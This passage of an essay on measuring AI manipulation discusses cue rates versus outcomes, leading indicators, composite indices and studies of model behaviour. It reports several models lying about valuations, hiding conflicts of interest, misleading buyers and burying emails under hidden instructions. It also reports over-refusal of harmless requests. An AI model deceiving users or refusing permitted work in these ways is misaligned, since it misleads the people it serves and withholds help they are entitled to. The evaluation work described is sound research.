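As with flipped beliefs, the data do not rule out a modest effect. Simple 95% confidence intervals run from about −4 to +6 points for strengthened belief and from about −2 to +5.5 points for petition signing.

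Prentice's equation could still hold despite these figures if cues hardly influence people, since using three times as many would then hardly change the outcome. But the cue rate would still be a poor surrogate, for a different reason, because we could infer almost nothing from it about what people believed or signed.

A more direct test would compare participants whose conversations contained the same number of cues but took place under different instructions. If Prentice's condition holds, the same share of each group should have signed the petition. Akbulut and colleagues aim to release their data, which might make this comparison possible. The comparison would still need care, because the cues were not assigned at random and pressure was unnecessary when a user agreed at once.

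Even a successful test would apply only to the systems and instructions in the comparison. Like the pill in Prentice's example, a model that persuades people by leaving out inconvenient evidence could change the outcome without changing the surrogate.

### Process harm as a wrong in itself

Prentice's condition, however, matters when developers count cues to predict something else, and they may care about the cues themselves. Akbulut and colleagues regard manipulation as *pro tanto* harmful, meaning that the harm always counts against it, even if a benefit sometimes outweighs it. On this view, the cue rate is not a surrogate, so developers don't need to validate it against changes in belief.

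Surgery without consent is a useful comparison for AI manipulation. A surgeon who operates on a competent adult without permission wrongs the patient even if the operation succeeds, so an auditor can count such operations without having to show that these patients recover more slowly.

Donabedian drew a similar distinction between judging care by values and judging it by outcomes. If some doctors give orders and others let patients decide, a society may prefer one style because of its general values. This judgement needs no data on outcomes, and Donabedian considered it a valid judgement of quality as long as its basis is explicit. Researchers would need such data to find out which style makes patients more likely to follow advice, and whether following it improves their health.

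The reply succeeds, but it supports a narrower claim than developers may want to make. A high cue rate can justify saying that a model tries to manipulate people more often, but not, by itself, that the model is more dangerous or that halving the rate would halve the damage. El-Sayed and colleagues expect process harm to lead to outcome harm, which is a causal claim and needs the same kind of evidence as a claim about a heart drug.

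Treating the cue rate as a direct measure of harm also makes its construct validity more important. Researchers who use cues to predict harm can learn from outcomes that some cues are irrelevant. If the cues themselves count as the harm, later results can't correct the list, so the measure's validity depends entirely on whether each cue really is manipulative. The poor agreement between experts and the LLM judge on difficult cases is therefore a more serious problem here.

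### Texas City and the wrong outcome measure

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. At the urging of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, BP set up an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel, examined all five of the company's US refineries.

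BP had worked hard on personal safety, which covers accidents such as slips and falls, and its injury rates had improved considerably. But Izundu's news report quotes the panel's conclusion that BP had mistaken this improvement for evidence of acceptable "process safety". In the oil industry, that term means preventing fires, explosions and dangerous leaks, and it has no special connection with process measures.

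Meanwhile, BP gave too little attention to the warning signs of a major accident. According to ISHN's *Report details safety shortcomings at BP refineries*, consultants described dangerously thin pipes that the company had ignored, overdue equipment tests, and near misses it had not learned from.

Even if the injury rate was accurate, it was a poor guide to explosions because slips and explosions have different causes. Better boots, for example, don't keep a pipe from corroding. Common accidents also dominate any simple count. Suppose a refinery cuts its minor injuries from 50 a year to 30 while its annual risk of an explosion rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The next year's record will almost certainly show fewer injuries and no explosion, although the refinery has become much more dangerous.

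Texas City is therefore also a warning about outcome measures. If complaints about a health chatbot fell every month, that would reveal very little about whether it occasionally talks a user out of taking insulin.

Safety engineers distinguish between lagging and leading indicators. A lagging indicator, such as the number of injuries, records harm that has already happened. A leading indicator, such as the number of overdue pressure tests, tracks a condition that makes future harm more likely. After the explosion, the Chemical Safety Board called on BP to improve its incident reporting and use new indicators of safety performance.

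A leading indicator for the health chatbot could be the share of conversations about prescribed medicines in which it discourages the user from consulting a doctor. The company could also collect near misses, such as cases in which a pharmacist stepped in just before a user stopped taking a drug.

Process measures are often leading indicators and outcome measures are often lagging ones, but an outcome can also be a leading indicator. A changed belief, for example, is an outcome of a conversation and may also be an early warning that someone will lose their savings. Donabedian described medical care as a chain in which each result becomes the means to the next, and warned that conclusions become less secure as the distance between two links grows. Researchers need evidence both that a guilt trip changes a belief and that the changed belief leads to the lost savings.

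Leading indicators for rare disasters are difficult to validate statistically because too few disasters occur. Engineers can rely on physics instead, since they understand why a thinning pipe eventually bursts. Psychology offers similar reasoning about manipulation. For example, a false deadline leaves people less time to check what they have been told. The heart drugs are a reason for caution, because their mechanism also seemed convincing before the trial.

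How much proof an indicator needs depends on what people will do with it. Weak evidence can justify replacing a pipe, because replacing a sound one only wastes some money, but prescribing a drug takes stronger evidence because the wrong one can kill. Similarly, an unvalidated process measure can be good enough to justify removing false deadlines from a chatbot, since users lose little if the deadlines were harmless. The same measure may be too weak to justify declaring a chatbot safe because it uses few manipulative cues, since a mistake there could do serious harm.

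### Matching the measure to the purpose

Donabedian expected assessments of medical care to produce "a complex profile" instead of a summary judgement, because quality has to be judged in particular respects and for particular purposes. The same reasoning applies to manipulation, because a developer testing a new model and a court hearing a complaint need different evidence.

Process measures are easiest to use for comparing versions of a model, provided the same judge scores both. In one hospital study that Donabedian describes, one of two assessors regularly gave lower ratings, but either would have ranked the hospitals in the same order. Critics faulted another study for comparing care in two regions of Canada when different observers had assessed each region. A developer who changes the LLM judge along with the model would create the same problem.

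Liability usually requires evidence about outcomes. The EU AI Act, for instance, prohibits certain manipulative techniques only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A cue rate might help establish a pattern of behaviour, but it cannot show that the assistant caused a particular customer's loss.

| Purpose | Most suitable measure | What it risks missing |
|---|---|---|
| Screening before release | Cue rate under several kinds of instruction, plus trials with people on high-risk subjects | Tactics that are not on the list, and rare or delayed harm |
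| Comparing versions | Cue rate with the same scenarios and the same judge | A new version that influences people by means the cues do not cover |
| Monitoring use | Leading indicators for serious harm, plus reports of harm and near misses | Harm that users do not notice or report |
| Establishing liability | The conversation itself, the person's loss, and evidence of what would have happened otherwise | Failed attempts, and small harms spread over many people |

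## Whether a manipulation score carries over to other tasks

Suppose one model uses manipulative tactics in 5% of its replies when selling supplements, and another uses them in 20%. Concluding that the first model is also safer for pension advice assumes that each model has a stable tendency to manipulate across tasks. Google DeepMind's results varied by subject and country, but they cover only one model, so they can't be used to test that assumption.

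### One trait or a collection of different things

Some scores reflect a single underlying trait. Skill at arithmetic causes right answers on an arithmetic test, so pupils who do well on one half usually do well on the other. If manipulation scores work this way, the correlations between tasks should all be positive, and their size will depend on how strongly each task's scores correlate with the trait. If scores on two tasks each correlate at 0.7 with the trait and have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49.

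Other scores are indexes, which combine different things because people care about all of them. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Apgar score, which adds up five signs of a newborn baby's condition. The total can be useful even if the signs don't correlate. An index of manipulation could similarly add up false sales claims, guilt trips and hidden conflicts of interest, even if they correlated only weakly.

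An index summarises only the measures its builder included. If no common trait underlies a model's behaviour in sales talk and health advice, good behaviour in one is no reason to expect it in the other. A buyer who wants a single number to predict behaviour in a new setting needs a score that measures such a trait.

### Six models in six tasks

Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested whether models that manipulate more in one task also do so in others. They put six models through 13,590 scenarios: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. (Their appendix lists the API names of GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, so two of the models may be older than their labels suggest.)

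The researchers varied three conditions in every task. Framing had five levels, from a ban on manipulation to explicit permission. Incentive had three levels, from no reward to a high reward. Difficulty also had three levels, based on how strongly the situation worked against the model, for example through the severity of a product's defects. The last column below gives the average size of the effects of framing, incentive and difficulty, in that order, with the largest in bold. These effects can be compared within a row but not between rows.

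| Task | What the model does | What counts as manipulation | Framing / incentive / difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Splits 100 tokens with a copy of itself, in proportion to the valuations they state | Overstating its valuation by more than 10% | 0.112 / **0.250** / 0.034 |
| Debate | Argues the false side of a claim before three language models acting as jurors | Moving the jurors' average belief by at least 10 points out of 100 | 0.007 / 0.014 / **0.056** |
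| Village Commons | Decides in each round how many of its 20 tokens to put in a shared pool | The share of tokens it keeps | **0.168** / 0.054 / 0.023 |
| Sales | Answers a buyer's five factual questions about a product | The share of answers that are false or misleading | 0.026 / 0.010 / **0.087** |
| Committee | Rates four candidates while hiding a tie to one of them | How far it favours that candidate in its private ratings | 0.327 / 0.181 / **0.603** |
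| Inbox Triage | Sorts 20 emails under a hidden instruction to play down one subject | How much more often it buries important emails on that subject than on others | **0.104** / 0.079 / 0.017 |

For the first five tasks, the researchers ranked the models by how much they manipulated when they had explicit permission. A poster by Zaman and colleagues gives the rank correlation for each pair of tasks:

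| | Debate | Village Commons | Sales | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bargaining** | 0.23 | 0.52 | −0.38 | 0.29 |
| **Debate** | | −0.60 | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| **Village Commons** | | | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| **Sales** | | | | 0.26 |

The average correlation is 0.055, and four of the ten are negative. The most manipulative model in Debate was the least manipulative in Sales. Zaman and colleagues conclude that models have no stable propensity to manipulate.

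### How much six models can establish

Six models are very few for estimating these correlations. A rank correlation between six items has to reach about 0.89 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and none of the ten correlations comes close. Their average is more informative than any single one. If we treat the five tasks as repeated ratings of the same six models, and assume that every pair of tasks has the same true correlation, a rough 95% interval for that correlation is −0.14 to 0.59. The results are therefore evidence against a trait strong enough to produce correlations of 0.8, but are compatible with one that produces 0.3 or even 0.5.

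In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) give an example of the problem from other safety tests. They examined whether tests of AI agents, which act through software tools, could stand in for one another. In R-Judge, a model labels records of an agent's behaviour as safe or unsafe. AgentHarm measures whether a model will carry out harmful tasks. With seven models, the correlation between recognising safe records and avoiding harmful tasks was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off, but with 18 models it was +0.02. When the researchers repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, either positive or negative.

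Some of the manipulation rankings also depend on small differences. When permitted to manipulate, four of the six models overstated their valuations in Bargaining at rates between 47% and 59%, so a different sample could easily reorder them. Each model's rank in Village Commons comes from only 18 games. Wording seems to matter less, since the rankings held when Zaman and colleagues rephrased the framing instructions in Bargaining and Sales.

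### Tasks that count different things

Sales is a process measure because it counts what the model says, while Debate is closer to an outcome measure because it depends on whether jurors change their minds. The two kinds of measure can diverge even within one task, as they did in Google DeepMind's policy experiments, so the disagreement between Sales and Debate is weak evidence against a stable propensity. Three of the four negative correlations involve Debate. The average correlation is 0.26 for the six pairs of tasks without Debate and −0.25 for the four with it. Removing the task that fits worst will always raise the average, so 0.26 is probably too optimistic, but the difference in what Debate measures was a good reason to treat it separately before seeing any results.

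The published transcripts also cast doubt on some of the scores. In one debate, the honest debater, also a language model, defended a true claim about when Missouri repealed its school segregation laws but conceded in the second round. One juror's belief in the claim fell from 85% to 5%, and the scoring rule attributes the whole drop to the other side's manipulation. In a bargaining example, an agent with a true valuation of 1 stated 80. It had already described its valuation as modest, and the other agent had proposed that both state 80 to get an even split. The rule counts this as a lie, but it is hard to see who was deceived.

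A more basic problem with Village Commons is that it rewards selfishness even when there is no manipulation. Each token in the pool returns at most 1.8 tokens, shared among six players, so a contributor gets back no more than 0.3. A model therefore gets the maximum score by keeping everything, even if it openly announces that it will. The Committee score uses private ratings from before the discussion, when the model has not yet tried to influence anybody. Sales comes closest to what a regulator would worry about.

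The low correlations could therefore mean that manipulation varies by task, or that the tasks measure different things (lying, selfishness, bias and debating skill). The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that a developer could not have used any one of these scores in place of the others.

### Misrepresenting facts and misrepresenting actions

Zaman and colleagues suggest that the disagreement follows the philosopher John Searle's distinction between statements of fact and commitments to act. In Debate, Sales and Committee, they argue, the model misrepresents facts, and difficulty had the largest effect. In Bargaining and Village Commons, it misrepresents what it will do, and the incentive or the framing had the largest effect. If they are right, a test of false claims should vary how inconvenient the truth is, while a test of broken commitments should vary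 the instructions and rewards.

They noticed this pattern in the first five tasks and then tested it on a sixth, Inbox Triage. Before running it, they classified it as a task about actions and registered three predictions: that framing would have at least twice the effect of difficulty, that incentives would have little effect, and that framing would have the largest effect of the three. All three predictions held, and framing had about six times the effect of difficulty. Two of their more general predictions failed. Llama buried about 20% more of the important emails on the unwanted subject than on others even under an explicit ban, and permission did not increase this behaviour in Claude or GPT-5.5.

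A correct prediction about a new task is much better evidence than a pattern found afterwards, but the evidence for a split between tasks about facts and tasks about actions is still thin. Difficulty had the largest effect in 17 of the 18 model-task pairs involving facts and in none of the 18 involving actions. The evidence is weaker than these counts suggest, because six models doing the same task are not six independent tests of a claim about tasks. After allowing for this, the difference between the groups has a p-value of 0.106, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-value could hardly have been lower with only six tasks. There are only 20 ways to assign three of them to one group, so even a perfect split would have a two-sided p-value of 0.1 in a simple shuffling test.

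The classification is also open to dispute. A false valuation in Bargaining looks like a misstatement of fact, and if that task were reclassified, the pattern would no longer hold. In Sales, the effect of difficulty comes partly from the task's design, since a seller has less to lie about when the product has no defects.

Even if the split is real, there may be no general ranking within each group. With permission, GPT-5.5 overstated its valuation in Bargaining more often than any other model (59%), but it buried almost no emails. Llama ranked fifth in Bargaining and first in Inbox Triage. The rank correlation between these two tasks, calculated from the published rates, is about −0.2.

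Rankings can change within a single task too. Llama overstated its valuation least often overall in Bargaining, but the penalty for overstating hardly changed its behavior. The other five models nearly stopped when the penalty made overstating unprofitable, so Llama probably had the highest rate under that condition.

### What wider safety benchmarks show

No comparable study of manipulation covers dozens of models, but researchers have looked for single traits in other areas of AI safety. Refusal of harmful requests is a promising candidate for such a trait because developers deliberately train models to refuse. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined how 81 models responded to 398 requests from HarmBench, a widely used test of refusal.

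The researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty from which questions each model passed or failed. If one ability explains the results, adding more should not improve predictions. They fitted their statistical models to 80% of the responses and predicted the rest. The best version with one ability gave the actual results a typical probability of about 72%, and a version with three abilities raised this to 77%. The three abilities were refusing direct requests, refusing requests embedded in a longer context, and declining to reproduce copyrighted text. The copyright ability was the most distinct, perhaps because reproducing a text depends on having memorised it. Without the copyright items, two abilities still predicted better than one, but only by about one percentage point.

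Stewart and colleagues conclude that the HarmBench score does not measure a single attribute. That is strictly correct, but the three abilities correlated at 0.45 to 0.79. A model that refuses well in one way usually refuses well in the others, so a single refusal score loses information but is still meaningful. The manipulation tasks showed far less agreement.

Wang and colleagues also found two measures that agreed. AgentHarm scores had a correlation of 0.72 with scores on a test of whether models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safety training. This figure covers 19 models and adjusts for their general knowledge. Its 95% interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, but excludes zero. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so we should expect them to agree if models have a fairly stable tendency to comply.

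AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models but recognised only 4% of harmless records as harmless on R-Judge, so its safety score may partly reflect incompetence. A model that is bad at manipulation would likewise appear safer on a test like Debate.

Desai and colleagues made the broadest comparison, running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysing the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. They grouped benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure. Benchmarks of the same capability, such as reasoning, generally ranked models similarly, but benchmarks of the same safety concept often did not. On average, correlations were 0.29 higher within capability concepts than within safety concepts. The gap was larger among models released since October 2024, so older models do not explain the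 gap.

How benchmarks were scored often mattered more than the concept they measured. In a regression predicting how strongly two benchmarks would correlate, sharing a format (such as multiple choice or free text scored by an LLM judge) had a coefficient of 0.275, compared with 0.138 for sharing a concept. When formats were grouped only into LLM-judged and all others, format had a coefficient of 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared. Whether two manipulation tests agree could therefore depend on whether both use an LLM judge or only one does.

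*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) scored 25 models in a single format on six behaviours that support a person's control over their own life, with 500 prompts per behaviour and the same LLM judge throughout. The behaviours include correcting misinformation, encouraging learning and avoiding "value manipulation". The average rank correlation between behaviours, calculated from the published scores, is only about 0.08. Asking clarifying questions and correcting misinformation correlate at 0.70, while avoiding value manipulation and maintaining social boundaries correlate at −0.57. Noise is unlikely to explain this, because other judges ranked the models in nearly the same order on each behaviour.

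Only one of the six behaviours in Sturgeon and colleagues' benchmark concerns manipulation, and the test defines it unusually. A simulated user has an odd preference, such as a strong attachment to palindromes, and must choose between it and a conventional benefit such as more money. A model scores well by helping the user follow the preference and badly by steering them towards the benefit. This favours models that do as they are told, whereas maintaining social boundaries requires turning down a user who wants the assistant as a partner. The negative correlation between the two scores therefore makes sense, and it doesn't show that manipulation itself varies by task. An average across the behaviours can also hide a low score on one of them. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average of the 25 models and the lowest score for avoiding value manipulation. Sturgeon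 and colleagues advise against treating the benchmark as a leaderboard.

### What would vindicate a general score

A convincing test of a general manipulation trait would need many more than six models. An 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 between two tasks requires about 29 models, and a correlation of 0.3 requires about 85. Because models from the same developer share training methods, the test would need even more.

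The tasks should differ in subject but measure the same behaviour. For example, researchers could count misleading replies when each model sells a supplement, gives advice on debt and raises money for a campaign. A shared format can be enough to make scores agree, so researchers should score every task in at least two ways, such as with an LLM judge and by checking claims against a file of facts. If the models rank in the same order across subjects even when the scoring method changes, a common trait is a likely explanation. Researchers should also repeat each task, because a ranking that changes between runs cannot closely match the rankings from other tasks.

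The most demanding test of a manipulation score would be whether it predicts which models manipulate most in a new task. Researchers could calculate the score from several tasks, register their predictions for another, and then run that task. Zaman and colleagues registered predictions about the effects of framing and difficulty, but not about how the models would rank. The score should also predict better than simpler information, such as a model's developer or general capability.

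A mean score over several tasks can measure the underlying trait well without high correlations between the individual tasks. If those correlations averaged 0.3, a mean over about 10 tasks would correlate at 0.9 with the trait. If they averaged 0.055, the same accuracy would take about 73 tasks, and a buyer choosing a model to give pension advice would do better to test each model on that task.

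## Combining several measures into one number

A buyer who tests two models on pension advice may still not know which to choose. Suppose model A uses a manipulative cue in 30% of its replies and moves users' opinions by 4 points out of 100 more than an honest assistant would. Model B uses a cue in 10% of its replies but moves opinions by 9 points. Model A does worse on the process measure, and model B does worse on the outcome measure. Combining the two measures into a composite index would give the buyer a single ranking.

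### The case for one number

The buyer has to choose anyway. Choosing A implies that 5 extra points of opinion change are worse than 20 extra percentage points of replies with cues, and choosing B implies the opposite. An index makes this judgement explicit, so other people can dispute it, whereas readers of a profile make it privately, perhaps without noticing.

One number also lets a regulator rank every model and set a single limit, and it makes it harder for developers to quote only the flattering figure. With separate measures, B's developer could truthfully advertise B's low cue rate while A's developer advertised A's small effect on opinions.

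Statisticians have had the same argument about comparing countries. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, notes that the public finds one index easier to interpret than many separate indicators. Mazziotta (2024), of the Italian Institute of Statistics, argues for reducing the number of dimensions because the human eye cannot see more than three. Few people could consistently weigh ten columns of a table against each other, even though they can read them all.

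Opponents of indices, whom the OECD calls "non-aggregators", would leave a good set of indicators uncombined because they consider the weights arbitrary. They can also answer some of the arguments above. Ranking doesn't always require weights. For example, a model C that used cues in 35% of replies and moved opinions by 10 points would be worse than both A and B by any sensible rule. A regulator could also set a separate limit for each measure, although it would still have to make a value judgement about which cue rate is as unacceptable as an 8-point change in opinion.

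An index also doesn't prevent people from picking the figure they like, because its builder can choose the rule for combining the measures. With the scales used below, A's developer could choose equal weights and B's could put 60% of the weight on cues, and each index would make the rival look worse. Somebody has to set the rule before seeing the results. The argument about open trade-offs is the hardest to answer, because anyone who chooses between A and B is making a trade-off, whether or not they publish it.

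### Choosing and scaling the measures

The OECD describes ten steps for building an index. The most important ones here are selecting the measures, putting them on a common scale, weighting them, combining them, and testing how much the result depends on those choices.

Which measures belong in an index depends on what the index is for. The OECD warns against mixing inputs with outputs. For example, an index of how successfully a country innovates should count its new products but not its spending on research. Combining cues with opinion changes raises a similar problem. The cue rate belongs in an index meant to predict damage only if it helps to predict damage, and the evidence that it does is weak. An index of how objectionable a model's conduct and effects are together should include both the cue rate and opinion changes.

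An index can count the same thing twice if its measures overlap. In an index of countries' readiness for e-business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88. The OECD doesn't think the correlation alone justifies reducing their weight, because the two may still represent different aspects of readiness. Someone building a manipulation index would likewise have to decide whether to reduce the weight of false urgency and appeals to fear if models tended to use them together.

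The cue rate is a proportion and the opinion change is in points, so adding 0.30 to 4 would be meaningless. Several common methods solve this by comparing each model with the others in the test. Min-max scaling, for example, sets the lowest value on each measure to 0 and the highest to 1. If A and B are the only models, they tie under equal weights because each scores 0 on one measure and 1 on the other.

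Adding a third model can break this tie in either direction. If the third model has a cue rate of 0.50 and an opinion change of 2 points, B scores worse than A (0.50 to 0.39). If it has a cue rate of 0.05 and an opinion change of 20 points, A scores worse than B (0.50 to 0.26). On a leaderboard built this way, two models could swap places when another company releases a model, even though neither of the two has changed.

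Fixed ranges avoid this. If the cue-rate scale runs from 0 to 0.5 and the opinion scale from 0 to 10 points, dividing each result by the top of its range gives A 0.6 on cues and 0.4 on opinion change, and gives B 0.2 and 0.9. But whoever builds the composite has to choose the ranges, and that choice can change whether A or B ranks higher.

### Weighting and combining the measures

The table applies four rules to the two models. Higher scores mean worse behaviour. The geometric mean is the square root of the product of the two scores, and the maximum is the model's worse score. The last two columns repeat the calculation with an opinion scale that runs from 0 to 20 points, which halves both models' scores on that measure.

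| Rule | A and B, opinion scale 0–10 | Worse model | A and B, opinion scale 0–20 | Worse model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 0.50 and 0.55 | B | 0.40 and 0.33 | A |
| Average with 60% on cues | 0.52 and 0.48 | A | 0.44 and 0.30 | A |
| Geometric mean | 0.49 and 0.42 | A | 0.35 and 0.30 | A |
| Maximum | 0.60 and 0.90 | B | 0.60 and 0.45 | A |

The equal-weight result reverses because weights in an average act as an exchange rate between the measures, and changing the opinion scale changes that rate. With the shorter scale, one point of opinion change counts as much as 5 percentage points of cue rate, so B's extra 5 points are worth 25 percentage points. That is more than A's extra 20, which makes B the worse model. With the longer scale, one point is worth only 2.5 percentage points, so B's extra 5 points are worth 12.5 and A becomes the worse model. The builder could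 truthfully describe both versions as giving the two measures equal weight.

The ranking changes at an exchange rate of 4 percentage points. To decide whether to accept the index, a reader therefore has to judge whether moving everyone's opinion by one more point is worse than adding a manipulative cue to four more replies in every hundred. Probably no one could answer that with confidence, but stating the exchange rate at least makes the question clear. Readers would miss it if they were told only that both measures "count equally."

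Some developers of composite measures choose weights with statistical methods, such as principal components analysis, that look at how the measures vary together. But a correlation between two tactics is weak evidence of how much harm either does, and a rare tactic that persuaded people to stop taking insulin could get almost no weight. Other developers ask experts to divide a fixed number of points among the measures. The OECD considers this method best for at most 10 to 12 indicators, so it would suit Google DeepMind's eight cues better than CogManip's 15 strategies.

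Most indices use equal weights, as CogManip does when it adds its 15 scores. The OECD regards all weights as "essentially value judgements", whichever method produces them, even though equal weights can look neutral. Weighting individual measures equally can also give unequal weights to the categories they belong to. If an index has six measures of emotional pressure and two of dishonesty, weighting all eight equally gives emotional pressure three times the weight of dishonesty.

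### Which rankings survive a change of units

Economists ran into the problem of units when they tried to combine different kinds of pollution into one number. Ebert and Welsch (2003) warned in *Indikatoren der Umweltqualität* that many indicators then in use could give contradictory results about the state of the environment. Ebert and Welsch (2004) worked out which rules for combining measures avoid this problem in *Meaningful environmental indices*. In *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*, Welsch calls an index meaningful if it ranks situations in the same order whatever units the variables are measured in.

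The answer depends on whether the measures have a true zero and whether they share a unit. Weight has a true zero, so changing from kilograms to grams only multiplies every value by 1,000. Temperature in Celsius has an arbitrary zero, so changing to Fahrenheit also adds a constant. In simplified form, and for indices that take every measure into account and change without sudden jumps, the results are:

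| | Each measure has its own unit | All measures share a unit |
|---|---|---|
| True zero, positive values | Only a weighted geometric mean | Many rules, including arithmetic and geometric means |
| Arbitrary zero | No such index; only a ranking by one measure survives | Rules such as the arithmetic mean |

In the worked example, doubling the length of the opinion scale halves every model's score on that measure, which divides every geometric mean by the square root of 2. Because they all shrink in the same proportion, the models' order can't change. With the arithmetic mean, A's score falls by 0.10 and B's by 0.225, which is enough to reverse their order.

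The theorem removes the dependence on units but doesn't determine the weights. If cues have less than about 42% of the weight, even the geometric mean rates B as worse. The geometric mean also involves a value judgement, because it treats equal proportional increases as equally bad. A rise in the cue rate from 1% to 2% counts as much as a rise from 20% to 40%, although the second adds 20 times as many manipulative replies.

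The geometric mean has a more serious problem when a score is zero. An assistant that used no listed cue, like the calm supplement seller, and had a scaled opinion score of 0.9 would get √(0 × 0.9), or 0, the same as an assistant that did nothing wrong. The builder could replace the zero with a small number, but the seller's score would then depend on the number chosen. Using 0.01 would give a score of 0.09, while using 0.10 would give 0.30. Negative scores also cause trouble, and an assistant that annoys people may well get one by moving their opinions away from its goal.

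The effect of a geometric mean also depends on whether high scores are good or bad. The OECD recommends geometric means to builders who want to limit how far a strong result can make up for a weak one, but that advice assumes that high scores are good. When high scores are bad, uneven results get a lower, and therefore better, score from a geometric mean than from an arithmetic mean. B's low cue rate brings its score down from 0.55 with an arithmetic mean to 0.42 with a geometric mean.

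The builder could instead measure safety by subtracting each scaled score from 1. With the shorter opinion scale, A then scores 0.4 and 0.6, and B scores 0.8 and 0.1. Their geometric means are 0.49 and 0.28, so B is less safe, even though the geometric mean of the original scores ranked A as more harmful. Subtracting from 1 also makes the ranking depend on the opinion scale's range again. With the longer scale, A is less safe, with a mean of 0.57 compared with B's 0.66.

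Converting both measures into a common unit, such as expected financial loss, would make an ordinary average reasonable. But the conversion requires knowing how much loss a guilt trip or a change of opinion causes, and persuasion experiments have not established this.

### How a good score can hide a bad one

An average lets a good result on one measure compensate for a bad result on another. For example, when Google DeepMind's experiments gave Gemini a goal but no instruction to manipulate, Gemini's odds ratios for strengthening beliefs, compared with the information cards, were 3.53 in finance, 1.39 in public policy and 0.73 in health.

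The geometric mean of the three odds ratios (3.53, 1.39 and 0.73) is 1.53. The geometric mean is the natural average for ratios because a doubling and a halving cancel out. A reader who saw only the 1.53 would conclude that Gemini raised the odds of strengthening a belief by about half, which isn't accurate for any of the three subjects. A bank using that figure would greatly underestimate the effect in finance, and a health service would expect Gemini to do better than the cards when it did worse.

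If the health ratio fell to 0.20, the index would be 1, meaning no difference, even though the finance ratio was still 3.53. The weights can also reverse the result. If health had 80% of the weight and the other subjects 10% each, the index would be 0.91, and Gemini would appear slightly less effective than the cards.

Compensation is sometimes acceptable. If a model exaggerates slightly less about headphones and slightly more about kettles, a consumer agency may reasonably treat the two as cancelling out. It is much harder to accept that exaggerating less about headphones makes up for frightening people away from their doctors. The OECD similarly says that an analyst who believes a country's economic growth cannot make up for environmental damage should use neither an arithmetic nor a geometric mean.

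Taking the maximum score, or setting a separate limit for each measure, prevents a low score on one measure from offsetting a high score on another, but both methods have drawbacks. The maximum gives the same result for a model that scores 0.9 on every measure as for one that scores 0.9 on one measure and 0 on the rest. Errors also accumulate, so a harmless model that faces 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). A regulator who used either method would need accurate tests or only a few of them.

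### Components that pull in opposite directions

Improving one part of an index sometimes makes another part worse. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, August 2026) analysed how language models performed on eight safety benchmarks. None specifically measures manipulation. Most test whether a model refuses harmful requests, but one, OR-Bench-Hard, tests whether it answers harmless requests that look harmful.

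The full study covered 192 models, 134 of which had the complete data needed to compare the benchmarks' underlying structure. A single factor explained 47% of the variation in the models' estimated abilities. Three factors explained 77%, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues named them refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. One of their statistical checks supported two factors instead of three, but a single safety ability fitted the data poorly.

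Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Their correlations with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests, were between −0.67 and −0.77. Models that refused more harmful requests therefore tended to refuse more harmless ones too.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues identify two faults in an unweighted average of safety benchmarks. It gives extra weight to behaviour that several similar tests measure, and it hides the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. For example, HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and a third test all give stricter models higher scores, while only OR-Bench-Hard gives lower scores to models that refuse too much. If a developer made a model refuse more of everything, raising the first three scores by 10 points, lowering the fourth by 10 and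 leaving the other four unchanged, the average of all eight would rise by 2.5 points. The model would look safer even if its users found it much less helpful.

If the index contained only one test of each kind, the average would hide the differences between models. When two equally variable scores have a correlation of −0.7, the standard deviation of their average is only about 39% of either score's. Very strict and very lax models would both end up near the middle.

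A manipulation index could stay nearly the same while one of its components improves and another gets worse. Suppose it rewards models both for avoiding appeals to fear and for warning people clearly about real dangers. Training a model to avoid frightening language might raise the first score and lower the second, leaving the index almost unchanged even though users received fewer warnings about dangerous drug combinations.

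A composite can nevertheless be easy to measure. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose questions one at a time to suit each model, and after only 25 questions they could rank models in nearly the same order as the full composite did (a rank correlation of 0.92). A developer could therefore use a short, repeatable test to get a score that combines several kinds of behaviour. If the score changed, however, the developer could not tell from it which kind of behaviour had changed.

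### A composite and a tracker in use

Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) built a much larger composite in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. It combines 809 measures of how models treat people, drawn from 26 benchmarks. They tested ten models in conversations with simulated users. Some measures check for helpful behaviour, such as encouraging users to reason for themselves, and others check whether the model avoids harmful behaviour, such as undermining a user's other relationships.

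The table shows how often the top five models avoided harmful behaviour under two methods of combining the results. One method gives every conversation equal weight, and the other gives every benchmark equal weight.

| Model | Equal weight per conversation | Equal weight per benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.4% (1st) | 63.3% (1st) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.3% (2nd) | 58.5% (4th) |
| Grok 4.6 | 64.3% (3rd) | 58.6% (3rd) |
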